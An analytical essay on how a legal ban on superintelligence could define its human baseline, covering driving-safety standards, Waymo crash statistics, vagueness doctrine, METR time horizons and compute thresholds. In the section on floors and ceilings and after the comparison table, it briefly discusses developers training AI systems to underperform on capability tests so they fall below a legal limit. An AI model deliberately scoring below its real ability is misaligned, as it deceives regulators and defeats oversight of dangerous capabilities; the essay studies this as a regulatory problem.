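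Even this driver has some help from technology. The guidance bases the model on attentive people using driver-assistance systems and allows for slightly harder braking, at 0.85g, once the other car is fully in front. The harder braking would reduce the gap in the example by at most about 20 cm.

A precise model of a human driver can still be inaccurate. Researchers ran the regulation's two models through 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving, and both behaved rather differently from the people involved. One generally braked later than they did, so a car that matched it exactly would pass the test despite reacting more slowly than the real drivers had.

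The numbers also cover only three situations, in which a car ahead moves into the lane, moves out of it or brakes suddenly. A broader UN regulation for automated driving in general would again describe the standard in words. The Department for Transport expects it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", and would have manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one method is better. Regulators could specify a reaction time for braking on a motorway, but it is much harder to put a number on careful behaviour around a school bus, a cyclist and a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

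### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Regulators can count crashes once driverless cars have covered enough miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest published record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

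Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark, using a basic method that John Scanlon and colleagues described in 2024. They use police records to count the cars involved in crashes in the places where Waymo operates, then divide by the miles that people drive there. They try to make the comparison fair by using passenger cars on similar types of road. Later Waymo studies also give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

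Police records miss many minor injuries, while Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government. The researchers therefore raise the human figure, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This is reasonable, but if the 82% figure includes the same adjustment, it would be about 74% without it. Waymo would still be far ahead, but whether it met a legal requirement of an 80% improvement would depend on the adjustment.

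The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted people, so it represents an average driver, not the standard in the British Act. Waymo has a separate model of an ideal driver, who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulations published in 2022 of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The system outperformed both human baselines, but its lead over the ideal driver was much smaller. The simulations covered only a few reconstructed crashes, and Waymo designed both the driver model and the car.

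Deaths are harder to compare. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be normal in 270 million miles of ordinary driving. A difference of one or two could easily be luck. The Law Commissions noted that it may take billions of miles of driving to demonstrate a statistically significant difference in safety.

### Automatic braking raises the benchmark

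The people in Waymo's benchmark drive whatever is on the road, including cars that brake automatically when a collision is imminent. These systems are now standard on most new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found that they roughly halve the rate at which cars run into the back of others. As people replace old cars, the benchmark's human crash rate should therefore fall even if nobody drives more carefully.

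The Department for Transport cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars, many of which had driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This suggests that people in newer cars had somewhat fewer claims per mile than people in general, although the owners of new cars may also be more careful.

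Suppose technology in ordinary cars prevents a further share s of human injury crashes. If Waymo's own crash rate stays the same, its advantage falls from 82% to

1 − 0.18 / (1 − s)

Waymo would have 76% fewer injury crashes than people if s were 25%, and 64% fewer if s were 50%. The Institute of Highway Engineers suggested to the Law Commissions that self-driving cars should cause at least 75% fewer casualties than people. If a law applied that margin to injury crashes, Waymo's cars would pass today but fail once s rose above 28%, even though they had become no more dangerous.

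Part of the British Act's baseline also changes over time, because self-driving cars must make the roads safer than they would "otherwise be". If people would otherwise be driving cars that brake automatically, the comparison should include those brakes. That makes sense for road safety, since replacing a safe assisted driver with a more dangerous machine would be foolish.

### A floor for cars and a ceiling for AI

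A superintelligence bill could divide the work as Britain does. The legislature would name an idealised person, such as a competent professional with a stated set of tools, and a technical agency would write tests based on that person. Driving law shows that this can work without asking a jury in every case to imagine what a careful person would do. The Dutch version refers to a group that already has to meet an entry standard. It may be the easiest to adapt, because many professions have similar groups, such as examiners or senior grades.

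Driving is one task, and its worst failures are easy to recognise, so a regulator can count injury crashes per mile. Legal advice and scientific research have no similar unit. Even in driving, regulators have a detailed numerical model of a human driver only for a few situations on motorways.

The larger difference is that driving law uses the careful driver as a minimum standard, while a ban on superintelligence would use the human baseline to help set an upper limit. Manufacturers who are unsure exactly where the minimum lies can build a safer car. Waymo's lead over human drivers is large enough that a moderate error in the human crash rate hardly matters. Under a ban, developers would be tempted to build right up to the limit, where small errors in the baseline matter most.

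With a ceiling, an AI developer would also benefit if its system did badly on the test, whereas a carmaker wants its car to do as well as possible. The developer might train the system to hold back or submit a weaker version. Driving regulators have some experience of companies cheating, but they usually worry that a car will look safer in the test than it is on the road. Regulators enforcing a ban would have to worry that an AI had scored below its real ability.

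## Could a developer tell in advance which side of the line a system falls on?

A carmaker can test a finished car and keep it off the road until it is safe enough. An AI company can't do the same under a ban on developing superintelligence, because if the finished system turns out to be illegal, the company has already broken the law by building it.

Before training starts, a developer may not know how capable its system will become, or what level of ability the law forbids. Criminal law treats these two kinds of ignorance differently. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake is not a thief, but one who takes it deliberately is, even if he believes the law of theft doesn't cover suitcases. Similarly, a developer might have a defence if its model became more capable than anyone expected, but usually not if it had misread "human" in the legal definition. Courts therefore expect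 the legislature to make the rule clear.

### The American rule against vague laws

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that people can't tell what they prohibit, or that prosecutors can apply as they please. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. The Court objected that workers in any area earn a range of wages, and that people would not agree where a building site's locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" has the same gaps, because it specifies neither a population nor a point in that population's range.

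*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that raised the minimum sentence for illegally possessing a gun to 15 years if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, such as possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and then decide whether its risk was serious enough. Justice Scalia asked whether a judge should find the ordinary case through a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. After trying to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases, the Court held it void.

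In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court applied the same reasoning to a man facing deportation for two burglaries. The immigration law referred to crimes with a "substantial risk" of physical force. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this law also combined an imagined ordinary case with an unclear threshold.

A ban on AI that exceeds "human cognitive performance" in "most domains" relies on an imagined human and an unclear margin, so a developer would certainly cite both cases. The government would have a good reply, because the Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and prosecutors could test real people against a real AI system. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator, though a possible 20-year sentence would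 make them stricter. The challenge would be serious, but it's hard to say whether it would succeed.

A court might also uphold the law by narrowing it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a vague fraud statute by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks, the conduct it most clearly covered. A superintelligence ban most clearly covers AI that beats the best experts, or perhaps all humans together. Sponsors who left "human" undefined to keep the ban broad could therefore end up with one of the highest baselines.

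### Legal certainty in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, forbids punishment without law. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that people must be able to work out, with legal advice if necessary, which acts are criminal.

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacies. He argued that the definition of a "medicinal product" was too vague. The court upheld his conviction, partly because people in business can be expected to take special care over legal risks. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the Estonian courts had convicted a former head of the country's privatisation agency, partly for creating a risk of damage to the state. The court ruled in his favour because it found the offence too broad and its criteria too vague.

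A lawyer could have warned Cantoni, the supermarket manager, because French courts had already dealt with products like his. The first AI company to be prosecuted could afford better lawyers, but they would have no earlier cases to consult, because nobody has yet prosecuted a developer for building a system that exceeds human performance.

### "The law does this all the time"

Supporters of a ban can reply that law is full of open standards. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* quotes this objection from the writer TsviBT and answers that society can't risk errors about superintelligence. The lawyer also expected an AGI ban to rely on fines, which companies treat as a cost of doing business, but conceded that the threat of prison discourages people from going near the line. The Sanders–Casar bill does threaten prison, so the argument about fines applies less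 to it.

The supporters' best example is British driving law. A driver commits the offence of dangerous driving if their driving falls "far below" what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The test compares the driver with an imagined human and leaves the margin unspecified, and a driver who kills someone this way can go to prison for life.

The offence of dangerous driving works because most jurors have seen enough driving to recognise when it is dangerous. Few of them would know how well a competent virologist designs experiments. A driver who is unsure can also slow down, and an AI developer can similarly train a smaller model. Many supporters of a ban would welcome that, but the developer would need some idea of how much smaller the model should be.

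### How good are published human baselines?

Even if a statute specified which people to compare a system with, a developer would still need reliable scores from those people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They also proposed a checklist for designing, running and reporting such studies.

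*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists that review's main criticisms. Researchers used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and AI different sets of questions, and didn't report how uncertain the human scores were.

These faults could decide a case. Suppose five accountants average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 41 to 79, so an AI that scores 70 may or may not be better than accountants in general. With 100 accountants and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be 57 to 63, and the AI would clearly be better.

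Reporting standards would help outsiders notice such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The companies included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few out of every report.

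Romero and colleagues propose a way to estimate how the whole world would do without testing the whole world. They take published results from school and reasoning tests, describe the test-takers to a language model, and ask it what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. If that share is p, the question's difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has a difficulty of 2. The best versions of the method made small errors when the researchers used parts of a sample to predict the rest. But most of the world's adults have never taken these tests, so nobody can check the global figures directly. In a prosecution, one AI's guess about people would help decide whether another AI was illegal.

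### Measuring tasks in human time

METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it until mid-2026. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically had about four people attempt each one under a timer. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempted the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve of the form

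ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The numbers α and β describe the AI, and its time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose α is 6 and β is 1. The horizon is then 64 minutes, and the AI has a 27% chance of completing a task twice that long. If a law required 80% success instead of 50%, the same AI's horizon would be about 24 minutes. A legislature would have to choose the success rate as well as the number of hours.

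A limit in human hours would at least give developers a number, and no court would have to decide whether an AI had "exceeded" anyone. But equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The measurements are also least certain for long tasks, where a superintelligence limit would probably apply. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the legal limit had been 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence which side of it Opus 4.6 was on.

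In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 13 months of progress. Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March thought this was much too low. The November figure was close to the January forecast, though it came from different tasks.

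The new set also includes tasks that need judgement and have no automatic scoring. METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the best model "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

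A ban covering "most domains" would rely heavily on expert ratings, because much of the work in law, management and diplomacy has no automatic scoring. A developer could run an automatic test every night during training, but would have to guess how a panel of experts would grade the finished model's advice.

### Pay, time limits and recruitment

The time limit alone can reverse a comparison. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR's Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues gave seven AI research problems to 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI systems of the day scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the AI. Those systems are long out of date, but under a statute that didn't specify a time limit, they could have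 fallen on either side of the line depending on how long the test ran.

Payment affects how fast people work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives METR's rates for its task suite as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus goes to whoever finishes a task fastest. METR says this pushes its times towards the fastest that people can manage. Becker and colleagues paid the software developers in their trial by the hour because they worried that bonuses for finished work would lead developers to split tasks up or lower their standards.

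METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes people look faster than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these failures raised AI time horizons by 28–47%. A prosecutor would therefore want to count them, and the defence would object. A systematic error in human times as large as the normal variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of exactly how capable it is.

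Recruitment may matter most. METR finds most of its testers through its staff's professional networks. Testers need a degree from a leading university or more than three years' experience, and they must pass a qualifying task. Even qualified people can be slow in unfamiliar surroundings. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues reported that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A repair that takes a maintainer an hour could therefore count as a one-hour task or an 18-hour task, depending on who is timed. At the current pace, AI takes about 15 months to progress from one-hour tasks to 18-hour tasks.

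A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by running the human tests itself and publishing the scores and rules before the ban took effect. Burnell and colleagues would also give people and AI the same instructions and access to tools.

### Comparing the baselines on four tests

A developer would want to know whether it can measure a baseline before training ends and how much that would cost. A legislature should also ask how easily a developer could game the baseline and how much judgement the baseline leaves to a court.

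Testing people costs much more when they are more skilled and the tasks are longer. Testing 1,000 ordinary adults for ten hours each at $25 an hour would cost $250,000. TasteVal's 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000 and covered part of one job. At METR's rates, having four people attempt a single 200-hour task would cost between $60,000 and $200,000, so 228 such tasks would cost roughly $14–46 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but finding enough qualified people with five free weeks would be harder.

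| Baseline | Human level known before training ends? | Cost of measuring people | Main way to game it | Judgement left to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Yes | Low | Choose tasks that ordinary people find easy | Little, if the law names the population and tasks |
| Median skilled worker | Yes, for tasks of up to a few days | Moderate to high | Recruit unusually strong "typical" workers | Some, mainly over who counts as skilled |
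| Best expert | Only for experts who agree to take part | High | Argue that someone better exists | A great deal |
| Expert team | Rarely, since large projects take months or years | Very high | Argue for a bigger team or budget | A great deal, unless the law fixes size, time and budget |
| People using current AI | Yes, but each new tool makes the scores out of date | High, and repeated | Release better tools to raise the baseline | Some, mainly over which tools count |
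| A state or all humanity | No | Nobody can buy this test | Hide abilities that matter in a conflict | Almost everything |

A developer could also game any of these baselines by making its AI do badly on purpose.

To make the comparison, a developer needs to know the system's abilities as well as the human level. During training, a developer can test unfinished versions of the model and predict the final result from smaller models, but these forecasts are less reliable for particular skills than for general performance. The American proposals also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold. A model might be legal when training ends and exceed the threshold a month later, when a customer connects it to better software.

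A cautious developer would have to stop early. If the limit were 100 human hours and measured horizons could be too low by a factor of 2.3, the developer should stop at about 43 hours, which at the current pace is four months before the limit. That may be acceptable for a ban meant to keep developers away from superintelligence. With an expert team or humanity as the baseline, the developer couldn't calculate a safety margin.

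### Replacing the human with a compute limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids these problems by limiting computing power instead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller runs.

A developer can check this limit before buying any computing time. For a standard language model, the number of operations is approximately

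C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens needs 9.6 × 10²³ operations and would be just under the limit. With 9 trillion tokens, it would need 1.08 × 10²⁴ and be over. Inspectors can check too, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

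The limit matches the danger less closely. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026, yet training either again would be illegal. Training ESM3, which took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations, would also be illegal unless regulators made an exception, even though ESM3 only models proteins.

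A fixed compute limit also allows more capable systems each year, because developers find more efficient methods. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for five years, a run at the treaty's limit would match the performance that takes about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. The estimate's confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the improvement over five years could be from 18-fold to about 10,000-fold.

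Another estimate that Tadepalli cites suggests much slower drift. It attributes most of the progress up to 2023 to methods that work better at larger scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain to methods that help equally at any scale. If that is right, limiting the size of training runs would also limit some of the gains in efficiency. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and let the parties change the thresholds, rather than count on this effect. But a researcher trying to tell whether a new idea would "materially advance toward ASI" would face the same kind of uncertainty that the compute limit was supposed to remove.

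The lawyer who criticised outcome-based bans expects legislators to choose compute limits because they are easy to measure, and expects company lawyers to find the loopholes. One likely loophole is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers and gains ability without a large training run of its own.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold. A superintelligence ban could similarly presume that any training run above a stated size was illegal, and let the developer argue that the resulting model would stay below a human baseline. Most developers would then know before training began whether their run was allowed. A developer that wanted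 to exceed the limit would still have to persuade a regulator with forecasts from smaller models, because the larger model would not yet exist.
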